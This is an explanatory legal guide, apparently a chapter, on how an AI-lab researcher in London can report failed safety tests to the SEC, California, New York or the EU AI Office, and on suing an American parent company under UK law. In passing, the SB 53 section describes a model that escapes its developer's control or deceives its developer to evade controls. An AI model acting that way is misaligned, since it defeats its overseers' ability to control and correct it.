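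## Reporting to a regulator in another country

Most regulators will read a report from anyone, anywhere. The SEC, the attorneys general of California and New York, and the European Union's AI Office can act on an email from a researcher in London if it concerns a law they enforce. But if her employer then dismisses her, American and EU laws will usually give her no remedy. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, says in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that American regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

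The researcher therefore has to rely on British law, and British law protects a report to a foreign regulator only under fairly strict conditions.

### Telling the American parent, or a lawyer

A report to her own employer is the easiest kind to protect. Section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* also lets her report to someone else if she reasonably believes that the failure relates "solely or mainly" to that person's conduct, or to a matter for which that person is legally responsible. The American parent trained, tested and released the model, so she can report the failed tests directly to the parent. A report to the parent would be harder to justify if the London subsidiary had run the tests and approved the release, because the failure would then relate mainly to the subsidiary's conduct.

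Under section 43C, if the subsidiary authorises its staff to use a hotline run by the parent, a report to the hotline also counts as a report to the subsidiary. This can matter later, because a worker who has already told "her employer" can more easily justify going to an outsider. A report made to the parent as the responsible company, outside such a hotline, may not count as telling her employer. She can avoid this problem by copying in her London manager.

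The SEC probably does not have "legal responsibility" for securities fraud in the sense that would make it a responsible person too. If it did, workers could report to any regulator on the easiest terms, and Parliament would have had no reason to create a list of prescribed persons.

She can also talk to a lawyer. Section 43D of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a disclosure made "in the course of obtaining legal advice" and sets no further conditions about the recipient, so she should be able to show the test results to an American securities lawyer. If the lawyer then sends them to the SEC for her, that is a new disclosure that needs its own protection.

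### The conditions for telling a foreign regulator

Section 43F of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers reports to prescribed persons, whom the Secretary of State names by order. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the recipient is prescribed to deal with the failure she is reporting. The Health and Safety Executive is on the list, as its page *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* confirms, and so are the Information Commissioner and members of the House of Commons. The list does not include the SEC, the American attorneys general or the AI Office.

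That leaves section 43G, which covers reports to anyone else. As the *Employment Rights Act 1996* stood in January 2025, the researcher has to meet all of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
- She is not making the report for personal gain.
- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person, or she has one of two excuses for not doing so.
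- The report is reasonable in all the circumstances.

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which created these rules, originally required good faith as well. Parliament removed that requirement in 2013 but kept the ban on personal gain.

To report internally, she needs a reasonable belief that her information tends to show a relevant failure. Section 43G is stricter because she must also reasonably believe that her allegations are true. She can safely state the dates of the failed test and the release if she has the records, but she needs evidence about the directors to allege that they are covering it up.

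She can usually meet the condition about earlier reports by emailing her manager first. She is excused from this if she reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she reports to it or to a prescribed person. A general fear probably isn't enough, but she would have a good argument if the company had fired the last two people who complained about a release. She is also excused if she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence, but only if nobody is prescribed for that kind of failure. The company could answer that the Health and Safety Executive is prescribed for dangers to the public from people's work.

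A tribunal deciding whether the report was reasonable must consider who received it, how serious the failure is, and whether the failure is continuing or likely to happen again. It also considers whether the report broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. If the whistleblower reported internally first, the tribunal looks at what the company did about it and whether she followed the company's procedure.

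Nothing in this list counts against a report because the regulator is foreign. If the researcher believes the parent broke California's SB 53, California's Attorney General can act on her report, and the Health and Safety Executive can't. A tribunal should accept a report to the Attorney General much more readily than one to a newspaper. This is an inference from the wording, since the leading cases do not involve AI staff who reported to regulators abroad. The wording also suggests that she should send each regulator only the material relevant to the laws it can enforce.

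Section 43H covers exceptionally serious failures. It drops the condition about earlier reports, but she must still reasonably believe that the report is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably, particularly in her choice of recipient. The failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and her believing that it is isn't enough. She has a strong case for going straight to a regulator if the tests showed that the model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus and the release is tomorrow, but almost no case if they showed that it makes more arithmetic errors than the company advertises.

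She would lose this protection if her disclosure were a crime under British law, whoever received it. Disclosing personal data without the permission of the company that controls it can be an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018, although there is a public interest defence. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power, or with the intention of benefiting one, and any foreign government agency counts as a foreign power. Someone who reports a danger to the SEC normally means to protect investors or the public, so a prosecution seems very unlikely. She still has good reason to leave users' conversations, source code and model weights out of her report.

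### Tips and awards at the SEC

Any individual can send the SEC a tip, regardless of nationality or where they live. The tip must concern a possible breach of American securities law, such as a false statement to investors about a company's tests.

The SEC must also award between 10% and 30% of the penalties to someone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of over $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If the researcher's tip led to a $50 million penalty, she would get between $5 million and $15 million, many times the value of her unvested shares.

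People abroad can receive these awards. In September 2014, the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living in another country. A month earlier, the appeals court in Liu v Siemens had held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not protect an employee in Asia. The SEC decided that the ruling did not affect awards. In its view, a case has enough connection with the United States if the SEC brings it there under American securities law, even if the whistleblower and the misconduct were both abroad. A researcher in London can therefore receive an award under the Act but have no protection under it if she is fired for reporting.

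The law firm Outten & Golden lists the United Kingdom among the five foreign countries that sent the SEC the most tips in the 2025 fiscal year, along with Canada, Italy, Germany and China. Few tips earn an award. Another law firm, Phillips & Cohen, says the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year, and its *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* puts awards at nearly $60 million. The year before, the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. Campaigners quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* worry that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps refusing awards, and the article extends that concern to whistleblowers abroad.

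### Whether an award counts as personal gain

The prospect of an award creates a problem in Britain, because sections 43G and 43H do not protect a report made for personal gain. Under section 43L, tribunals must ignore any reward payable "by or under any enactment", but "enactment" in a British statute normally means British legislation, and the SEC's awards are payable under American legislation. The company could therefore argue that the researcher contacted the SEC for the money and has no protection.

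She has two replies. First, Parliament evidently did not want whistleblowers to lose their protection because of official reward schemes, and that reason applies equally to an American scheme. Second, the condition is about why she made the report, and a person can accept a reward for something she would have done anyway. The second reply is stronger if she told her manager first, when she had nothing to gain, and weaker if she messaged a friend about retiring on the reward.

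A tribunal should probably accept the second reply on those facts, but the first is less certain. She could remove most of the risk by telling the SEC that she does not want an award. That may be sensible because the SEC rarely pays one, but she might be giving up millions of dollars to protect a claim worth much less. The ban on personal gain does not apply to reports to her employer, a responsible parent company or a prescribed person, so her email to her manager stays protected even if she later asks the SEC for an award.

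### Confidentiality agreements and Rule 21F-17

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023, the privately owned energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

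In July 2024, whistleblowers made a similar accusation against OpenAI, telling the SEC that the company's agreements had required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC has applied the rule to Anheuser-Busch InBev, a Belgian brewer with shares listed in New York. In 2016 the company paid $6 million to settle charges over improper payments in India and its treatment of an employee who had reported them. The employee had been talking to the SEC but stopped after signing a severance agreement with a large financial penalty for disclosure. Because the company settled, no court decided how far the rule reaches abroad.

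For the London researcher, Rule 21F-17 mainly deters her employer's lawyers from sending threatening letters. She cannot sue under it, and an English court deciding whether she broke her contract would not be bound to apply it. She would rely instead on section 43J of the British Act, which makes an agreement void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. That section applies only if her report to the SEC meets the conditions of section 43G or 43H. Rule 21F-17 has no such conditions, but it doesn't cover what she tells California's Attorney General or the AI Office.

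### The authorities in California and New York

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach by a large developer. Such a developer breaches the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, according to METR's July 2026 update to its summary of frontier AI laws.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the researcher can do so from London. A death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control is one such incident. A failed test usually isn't. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

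METR says the statute's whistleblower protection covers California-based employees, so the researcher would have to rely on section 43G in Britain. She would have a better case if she had told her manager first and the company had done nothing.

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says that her office's online portal accepts anonymous complaints and that her guidance applies to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. The article mentions no limit based on where the worker lives and no protection against dismissal.

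The RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a complaint in December 2026 that the parent has broken its duties under the Act would be premature. But James's office can act now on fraud, hacking, privacy breaches and poor data security, and the researcher could already report that the company had lied to customers in New York about the failed tests. For a British tribunal, that lie would also be a clearer breach of a legal obligation than anything the company is predicted to do next year.

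### What the AI Office can investigate

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the Union's market, even if they are based elsewhere. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act after its July 2026 amendments, shows that this rule remains in article 2. The Act does not generally apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A company that trains a model in California and sees it fail a test has therefore not breached the Act, but it might do so if it then releases the model in France.

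Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and mitigate the risk of large-scale harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that spells out how. METR notes that before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. A researcher who knows that her company left a failed test out of that report has information the AI Office needs. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for whistleblowers on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, say it is unclear whether a report about the risks of a model used only inside the company would qualify for protection.

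The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, opened its whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report violations in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive the reports, that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information, and that the whistleblower should hear the outcome within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel, so it is not neutral, but it says that nobody can yet verify how well these safeguards work in practice.

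For months the AI Office could receive tips through the channel but do little about the most important ones, because it had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

### Who gets European protection

Since 2 August 2026, article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The July amendments postponed some other rules, including most of those on high-risk systems, but Osborne Clarke's text shows no change to article 87. Before August, confidentiality was the main safeguard, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, although someone who reported a breach of product safety or privacy law might already have had protection.

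*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (EUR-Lex, 2019) protects workers only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach within its scope. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The breach can be in another organisation that they deal with through their work, so an employee of an Irish subsidiary can report the American parent. Article 6(4) gives someone who reports to an EU body the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority.

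However, a directive works through national law, so each member state had to write its own whistleblower statute, and a worker sues her employer under that statute. This causes some uncertainty, because a statute that lists the EU laws it covers may not yet mention the AI Act. Koivula and Koch warned of such delays and expected reports to national authorities to get the strongest protection. The delays matter less in Ireland, where the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 already covers breaches of legal obligations generally, including foreign ones.

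The Directive has no express rule about where a worker must be. AIWI, METR, and Koivula and Koch all link protection to a contract or working relationship governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch add that someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract is also protected. Corporate Compliance Insights goes further and suggests that employees of multinationals from outside the EU could qualify if they learn of a breach of EU law through their work.

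The narrower view is much safer to rely on, because a worker needs a court that will apply a member state's statute to her employer. A British tribunal has no reason to apply French whistleblower law to a London job just because the model is sold in Paris. Contracts specify the law of a country, such as Ireland, so it is also slightly misleading to describe one as governed by "EU law".

The table shows how this works for five people who send the AI Office the same report. The results are inferences because the rule is only four months old.

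| Where she works, and her contract | Can she use the channel? | Does the Directive protect her job? |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, with the Irish subsidiary | Yes | Yes, through Irish law |
| London, with the British subsidiary under English law | Yes | No, but British law may protect the report under section 43G or 43H |
| London, with the Irish subsidiary under Irish law | Yes | Possibly, because of her contract |
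| Zurich, with a Swiss subsidiary under Swiss law | Yes | No |
| San Francisco, with the parent under Californian law | Yes | No |

The researcher in Zurich is in the worst position. Switzerland is not in the EU, and its parliament rejected a whistleblower law for private companies in 2020. A Swiss court can treat a dismissal for whistleblowing as abusive, but the dismissal still stands, and compensation is capped at six months' pay, or £75,000 on a salary of £150,000. Swiss courts also generally expect an employee to report to her employer first.

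Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to reveal a business secret to a foreign authority. The secret needs some connection with Switzerland, so the article may cover the results of tests she ran in Zurich, while the results of tests the parent ran in California may fall outside it. She should see a Swiss lawyer before she contacts the AI Office or the SEC.

The San Francisco engineer has better options at home. California law doesn't protect her for reporting a breach of the EU's AI Act alone, but the same facts may also show a breach of SB 53, which she can report to the state's Attorney General. AIWI notes that she might also get protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders and she follows the SEC's separate procedure.

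### Anonymity when the law is weak

If the law doesn't protect a whistleblower from retaliation, her best defence may be to keep her identity from her employer. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a random sample of 30 from public lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Only four (13%) had sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Between 57% and 67% of the whole sample suffered retaliation.

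These figures are weak evidence of how well anonymity works. A whistleblower whose name never comes out is unlikely to become famous, so the lists are bound to leave out many of the successes. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and recommend that any future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.

Anonymity can also make a tribunal claim harder to win. To win in Britain, the researcher must show that the company dismissed her because of her report, which is difficult if the company can say it did not know she had made one. Beri and Baker mention that some whistleblowers go public for this reason, since retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to see. In a small safety team, anonymity may fail to protect her and still weaken her claim, because her managers can guess who had the test results but deny that they guessed. She could keep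 a dated copy of her report with her lawyer so that she can later prove it was hers.

Rewards seem to matter less than morals, at least among famous whistleblowers. At least 87% of the sample appeared to have a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one. But only four people had used a process that could have paid them, so we can't tell from the study how many more would have come forward for money. Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers may need more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because they risk unusually well-paid careers. This argument is stronger for people abroad, because a reward could compensate someone in Toronto or Zurich who has little hope of getting her job back.

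One proposal is to offer S visas to whistleblowers abroad. These visas allow foreigners who help American investigators to stay in the United States. That could help a whistleblower who faces threats at home or can no longer find work there, but it wouldn't give her any claim against her employer.

AIWI suggests that people without local protection may still want to use a foreign channel if it has strong confidentiality, expert staff and the power to act, but that they should speak to a lawyer first. It can put them in touch with lawyers who work for free. Koivula and Koch describe another AIWI service, Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask experts anonymous questions to find out whether a concern is serious, without revealing confidential information. METR lists LASST's legal defence fund, which helps pay lawyers' fees.

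### The order of the London researcher's reports

Suppose the researcher emails her London manager on 2 November 2026 and copies in the parent company's safety team. She describes the failed tests, the danger to users and the false statement to investors. Section 43C covers the email. Nobody replies, so two weeks later she shows the records to an American lawyer. Section 43D covers that disclosure.

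On 30 November she sends three reports. She tells the SEC about the statement to investors, California's Attorney General about the breach of the safety framework, and the AI Office about the test missing from the company's report. She includes no code or personal data. She has a good case under section 43G for all three, although her case for the SEC report is more doubtful if she has asked for an award.

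The company finds out and dismisses her in January. A tribunal will ask what the main reason for the dismissal was. If it was her email to her manager, the dismissal is automatically unfair, even if the report to the SEC was unprotected. The company therefore has an incentive to say that it had no objection to the email and dismissed her for going to the SEC. A December message in which an executive complains about "the November email" would be very useful to her. If the company had also cut her bonus, that claim would be easier to prove, because a protected report only has to have materially influenced a detriment short of dismissal.

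Her position would be much weaker if she had gone to the SEC on 2 November without telling anyone at the company. She would have no protected email to rely on and would have to prove that she reasonably expected retaliation or that the failure was exceptionally serious.

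## Suing the American parent, and contracts that choose American law or courts

The London researcher's dismissal letter will come from the British subsidiary, even if someone in San Francisco decided to send it. She can name the subsidiary, the American parent and individual managers in one tribunal claim, but each is liable for different things. A Supreme Court judgment of 2 December 2026 has reduced what she can claim from managers. Her share agreement with the parent may also require disputes to be heard in an American court.

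### The subsidiary and its parent

The subsidiary is the obvious defendant. She can claim against it for unfair dismissal and for any earlier detriment, such as a cut bonus.

If a worker has no employment contract with the parent, she can't claim unfair dismissal against it. But section 43K of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines "employer" more broadly for detriment claims. Parliament wrote it largely for agency workers. It applies when one organisation introduces or supplies someone to work for another, and the organisation that in practice substantially determines her terms of work counts as her employer.

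The leading case is about a junior doctor, Chris Day. An NHS trust employed him, while a separate body, Health Education England, arranged his training and placed him there. He said Health Education England had punished him for reporting unsafe staffing. Two tribunals held that it couldn't be his employer. In 2017 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a contract with one organisation does not rule out a second employer under section 43K, and that two organisations can both substantially determine a person's terms.

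An AI company's parent often decides a London researcher's grade, shares and projects, so she can probably show that the parent determined many of her terms. It is harder to show that the subsidiary "supplied" her to the parent. If the subsidiary charges the parent for research, as OpenAI's does, she can argue that it supplies its researchers. The company will reply that the subsidiary supplies research, just as a law firm supplies advice without its lawyers becoming the client's staff. Daily instructions from an American manager would help her case. No reported case seems to have applied section 43K to an AI company.

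### Bringing a foreign defendant before the tribunal

The tribunal also needs jurisdiction over each defendant. Since EU rules stopped applying at the end of 2020, the main rule has been section 15C of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982, which lets an employee sue her employer in the part of the United Kingdom where she habitually works, wherever the employer is based. An engineer in King's Cross whose contract is with the San Francisco parent can therefore sue the parent in London. A foreign employer with a British branch also counts as British in a dispute about that branch's work.

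Section 15C refers only to "the employer", and the cases on other defendants are not entirely consistent. In 2024 the judge in *Stena Drilling PTE Limited v Tristan Smith* described sections 15C and 15D as the only route to jurisdiction in newer employment cases. But Anderson (2024) notes in *International and territorial jurisdiction* that both sides had accepted this, so the judge did not have to decide it.

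The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Peder Prähl & Ors v Sebastian Lapinski* (2025) is more helpful to claimants. Mr Lapinski had moved from Stockholm to London to become a member of a partnership in the Triton investment group. He brought a discrimination claim against the partnership and six individuals, three of whom lived in Sweden. The three in Sweden argued that the tribunal had no power over them because it had posted the claim to their Stockholm office and they were not in Britain when they received it. The appeal judge held that posting the claim was enough, and that the changes made at the end of 2020 were meant to leave claimants no worse off than before, including in claims against individuals.

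A manager in San Francisco should be in no better position than one in Stockholm, but that is an inference, because the old EU rules treated defendants outside Europe differently. HSF Kramer describes another 2025 ruling, Cable News International v Bhatti, in which the tribunal also had jurisdiction. The claimant was a journalist who worked mainly in Asia for an American employer, under a contract governed by the law of Georgia. The appeal judge confirmed that tribunal claimants don't need permission to serve a claim abroad, although claimants in the civil courts often do. The defendant only needs to have actually received the papers, for example through a British subsidiary.

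The closest case to the researcher's is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *TwistDX Limited & Ors v Dr N Armes & Ors* (2024). Niall Armes founded a British company that developed a way of copying DNA to diagnose infections. The American company Abbott Laboratories bought the company's parent in October 2017. Dr Armes and his wife, the chief operating officer, lost their jobs in May 2018. They said they had reported design faults. They sued the subsidiary, Abbott and three people in the United States, arguing that Abbott controlled the subsidiary so closely that it counted as their employer for the purposes of jurisdiction.

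The tribunal refused to throw out the American part of the claim at an early stage, and the appeal judge upheld that decision. The parties disputed how far Abbott controlled the subsidiary, and Abbott's side had produced little evidence about it. This is encouraging for AI staff, but the judge decided only that the argument was not hopeless, and he was applying the old EU rules. Getting that far had taken almost six years from the dismissals, and he said the case had the feel of "a war of attrition". A researcher who can get everything she needs from the subsidiary has good reason to think hard before adding the parent.

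### Claims against individual managers

Under section 47B(1A) of the 1996 Act, a whistleblower can bring a claim against a colleague personally for subjecting her to a detriment because of her disclosure. The colleague must work for the same employer or be its agent. A San Francisco manager on the parent's payroll doesn't work for the British subsidiary, so the researcher would have to show that the subsidiary had authorised him to manage its staff as its agent. Dr Armes and his wife sued the three Americans on that basis. A manager has a defence if he reasonably relied on the employer's assurance that his actions were lawful.

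Until this month she could also have claimed against the manager for the dismissal itself. The Court of Appeal allowed such claims in Timis v Osipov (2018), the later stage of the case about the oil executive who reported problems in Niger. It let him recover about £1.7 million from two directors who had brought about his dismissal. Browne Jacobson's *Whistleblowing detriment vs dismissal the Court of Appeal gives its verdict* explains that the ruling also made the employer liable for what such colleagues did, which gave employees a second way to claim for a dismissal.

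Section 47B(2) excludes an employee's claim when the detriment "amounts to dismissal". In Osipov, the Court of Appeal read this as excluding only claims made directly against the employer. *Whistleblowing dismissal as a detriment* (Ion, 2025) explains that by November 2025 the same court thought this reading was wrong but was bound by the earlier decision.

Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court rules employees cannot bring whistleblowing detriment claims based on dismissal* describes one of the two cases before the court. Ian Rice was head of UK sales at Wicked Vision until February 2021. The company said he was redundant, but he said the owner had decided to dismiss him for reporting abuse of the government scheme that paid wages during the pandemic. The court held that he could claim unfair dismissal but could not also treat the dismissal as a detriment. *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful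 appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice* (Crane, 2026) reports that the court overturned Osipov, reasoning that dismissal is always in law the employer's act.

The San Francisco manager who orders a dismissal in London is therefore no longer personally liable for it. The court's reasoning also seems to protect a parent that counts as an employer only under section 43K, although the judgment was not about parent companies. The researcher loses the easier causation test for detriment claims as well. The court recognised this difference and attributed it to Parliament's design of the Act.

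She can still claim against the manager for what he did before the dismissal, such as giving her a false performance rating or taking her off the safety team. She may also have a claim for what he does afterwards, such as warning another laboratory not to hire her. But the manager is in California, so the Bamieh case matters here.

### The prosecutor in Kosovo

Maria Bamieh was a British prosecutor who worked in Kosovo for EULEX, an EU mission to strengthen the country's justice system. From November 2008 the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) employed her on one-year contracts under English law and seconded her to the mission. In November 2014 the FCO did not renew her contract. It said the mission was shrinking and she had scored among the bottom three British applicants for the remaining posts. She said the FCO did not renew it because she was a whistleblower.

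Ms Bamieh claimed against the FCO and two colleagues. The FCO accepted that the tribunal could hear the claim against it, so the dispute was over whether the tribunal could also hear the claims against the colleagues. The FCO employed both of them and had seconded them on contracts similar to hers. Jonathan Ratel was her line manager from January 2013, and she alleged that he had started a series of investigations into her conduct. Catherine Fearon advised the head of the mission and had allegedly recommended suspending Ms Bamieh without an investigation. Neither colleague had spent much time in Britain for years.

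In June 2016 the employment tribunal decided it couldn't hear the claims against them. The judge described them as "citizens of the world" who happened to have British nationality and FCO contracts. She was uncomfortable with a result that separated them from their employer. But she thought it would be anomalous to hold Mr Ratel liable when the Czech manager above him, whom Ms Bamieh also regarded as her line manager, was outside the tribunal's jurisdiction.

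The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision in January 2018. Its president, Mrs Justice Simler, applied the usual test of connection with Britain to each colleague separately. Both worked for the British government under English law, in a mission that resembled an international enclave. They could have relied on the British Act themselves if mistreated for whistleblowing, so she found it difficult to see why they should expect to escape it as defendants. She also thought no other legal system was available.

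In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office & Ors v Bamieh* (2019), the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's result for a different reason. Lord Justice Gross agreed with Mrs Justice Simler that the colleagues' location was not decisive, but he thought she had examined the wrong relationship. A claim against a colleague is about how two people worked together, so the tribunal should ask how closely their working relationship was connected with Britain.

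Ms Bamieh had never worked with either of them in Britain. The FCO had sent them out separately, and they met only because of their jobs in the mission, whose interests all three had to put first. Mr Ratel had taken over from someone the FCO did not employ. Having the same employer was "little more than happenstance". If the mission had been purely British, the answer might well have been different.

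The judge found support in the rules on which country's law governs a civil wrong, which normally point to the place where the damage occurs, in this case Kosovo. He was also worried about the practical results, because Britain was an "outlier" in making colleagues personally liable and the head of the mission might have had to manage staff under several conflicting national laws. The mission's own code prohibited some disclosures that the British Act might protect. Ms Bamieh might have had no personal claim against her colleagues under EU law, but he considered that irrelevant because the test is only how strong the connection is.

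Some foreign lawyers were not persuaded. In comments published with *Liability of overseas co-workers for whistleblowing detriment (UK)* (Lister, 2019), the Italian lawyer Caterina Rucci found it strange that another law might govern relations between people whose contracts all chose British law. The German lawyer Othmar Traber thought that German courts would probably still have applied German law in an equivalent case.

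### The manager in San Francisco

In Bamieh, the claimant and the colleagues were all abroad. Lewis Silkin points out that this leaves open the case of a claimant in Britain whose colleague is overseas. British staff of an American AI company are usually in that position.

Suppose the San Francisco manager gave the London researcher a false rating two months before her dismissal. She can argue that the company intended them to work together, since it put her on his team and had him supervise her. She felt the harm in London, so the rule about civil wrongs that pointed to Kosovo in Ms Bamieh's case points to England in hers. The worry about conflicting laws is also weaker, because British law already governs how her London colleagues treat her.

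The manager can reply that he has never worked in Britain. His contract is with a Californian company, the project is in California, and very few countries would make him pay personally for a bad appraisal. If he supervises people in eight countries, he could be personally liable under laws he knows nothing about. He can also say that a team's "centre of gravity", in Lord Justice Gross's phrase, is where its managers are.

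Her argument is much stronger against a manager who supervised her every week, and so was in effect managing part of a London office, than against an executive who approved a list of 40 ratings and had never spoken to her. Until a higher court decides this, a careful lawyer would treat the claim against the manager as an addition to the one against the subsidiary.

The Act treats a colleague's retaliation as the employer's own, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Lewis Silkin thought it unclear whether this rule applies if the colleague is outside the Act's reach. The researcher can reduce this risk by also claiming for what the subsidiary itself did, such as using the false rating to cut her bonus.

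The dismissal claim can succeed even if a distant manager deceived the person who dismissed the researcher. In Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019), a line manager responded to Kam Jhuti's disclosures by falsely portraying her as a poor performer. Another manager believed this and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the disclosures were the real reason for the dismissal, because someone above her had hidden that reason behind an invented one. If the San Francisco manager deceives London's human resources staff in the same way, the researcher can still win against the subsidiary. The subsidiary might argue that someone employed by the parent is not above her in its own hierarchy, but that argument should fail if he runs her team in practice.

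### Clauses that keep disputes out of a British tribunal

An American company can't block claims under the 1996 Act with a contract that sends disputes to a Californian court or a private arbitrator. Section 203 makes a term void if it limits the Act or stops someone from bringing a tribunal claim under it. The main exceptions are settlements that the employee makes with independent advice or through the conciliation service Acas.

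In 2011 the law firm Clyde & Co asked the High Court to pause the tribunal claim of Ms Bates van Winkelhof, the solicitor who had worked mainly in Tanzania, because its members' agreement required disputes to go through mediation and arbitration. The judge refused because the clause was void to the extent that it kept her from the tribunal.

Section 15C's rules on *Jurisdiction in consumer and employment matters* limit forum clauses in the civil courts as well. An agreement about where the employee can sue counts only if the parties make it after the dispute has arisen or it gives her additional courts to choose from. A clause she signed on her first day can therefore add California as an option but can't remove London.

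Section 43J, which makes gagging clauses void, is narrower than section 203, which applies to any agreement. Section 43J covers only agreements between a worker and "his employer", including agreements other than the employment contract. A confidentiality clause in the researcher's contract with the subsidiary can't stop a protected disclosure. But section 43J might not void the same clause in her share agreement with the parent, unless the parent counts as her employer under section 43K.

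Share agreements can put a lot of pressure on staff to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit documents if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released former staff from the promise. A clause like that doesn't expressly forbid a protected disclosure but makes one extremely expensive, so a court would have to decide whether section 43J applies to a clause's wording or its effect.

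The table shows how common clauses in a share agreement would probably affect the London researcher. Most of the answers are inferences, because the cases about share plans involved brokers and salespeople who had joined competitors.

| Clause in the share agreement | Her tribunal claim under the 1996 Act | A separate contract claim for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Californian law governs | No effect on her statutory rights | Californian law will largely decide what the parent owes her |
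| Disputes must go to a Californian court | Void if it would block the tribunal | Probably doesn't bind her if the agreement counts as part of her employment |
| Disputes must go to arbitration in San Francisco | Void if it would block the tribunal | More likely to bind her, because section 15C is about courts |
| No compensation for unvested shares if she loses her job | Should be void if it would reduce her compensation for unfair dismissal | Probably binds her if English law governs |
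| Shares lapse if she discloses confidential information | She can claim that cancelling them was retaliation, if the parent is her employer under section 43K | Depends on the governing law and on public policy |

### When the parent sues first

An American parent could sue the researcher first, in the United States, for breaking the share agreement and ask for its shares back. English courts have twice stopped companies from doing something similar.

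In Samengo-Turner v Marsh & McLennan (2007), three reinsurance brokers in London had accepted bonus awards that were governed by New York law and sent disputes to New York's courts. When the brokers left for a competitor, Marsh & McLennan companies sued them in New York under the awards' repayment terms. The Court of Appeal held that the awards were part of the brokers' employment, even though some of the companies suing were not their formal employers. Under the EU rules, an employer could sue employees only where they were domiciled, so the court ordered the companies not to continue the New York case.

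The employee in Petter v EMC (2015) worked in England for a subsidiary of EMC, an American data storage company. The parent had given him stock under an agreement that chose Massachusetts law and courts. He also left for a competitor, and the parent sued him in Massachusetts. The Court of Appeal considered itself bound by the earlier case and made the same kind of order.

After the first of these decisions, the Oxford lawyer Adrian Briggs objected that the EU rules determined which cases European courts should hear, and did not give an employee a personal right not to be sued in New York. His objection is quite strong, because the brokers had agreed to New York's courts, which had their own view of whether to hold them to that agreement. But a right to defend herself at home is of little use to someone on an ordinary salary if the company can start the same case in Boston.

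Brexit removed the EU rules, but section 15C keeps their substance. If the employee is domiciled in the United Kingdom, the employer can sue her only there, and an earlier forum clause doesn't change this. In Gagliardi v Evolution Capital Management (2023), the High Court relied on the section to stop an American company from suing in the United States. The main result of the two older cases therefore seems to have survived. It is less certain whether courts will keep treating a parent that grants shares as an "employer", though *Prähl* suggests they will read the new section generously.

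The protection depends on where she is domiciled when the parent sues. If she has moved permanently to Lisbon, section 15C no longer protects her from a lawsuit elsewhere. An English order threatens the company with penalties in England but doesn't bind the American judge. That threat is serious for a company with a large London office but has little force against one with nothing in Britain.

### Why California's own rule does not help

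Section 925 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to make someone agree, as a condition of employment, to take a claim that arises in California to another state or country, or to give up California's legal protection for it. The employee can have such a clause set aside unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it.

The London researcher can't use section 925 because it covers only people who primarily live and work in California. It is also designed to help people keep their disputes in California, which is what she wants to avoid.

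An employee whose British contract sends every dispute to London might be in a better position if the company sends her to San Francisco for a year and dismisses her there. She could argue that she now primarily lives and works in California and that the dispute arose there. The company would say her home was still in London. Her case would be much stronger if she were dismissed near the end of the year than in the first month.

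### What the companies' own policies promise

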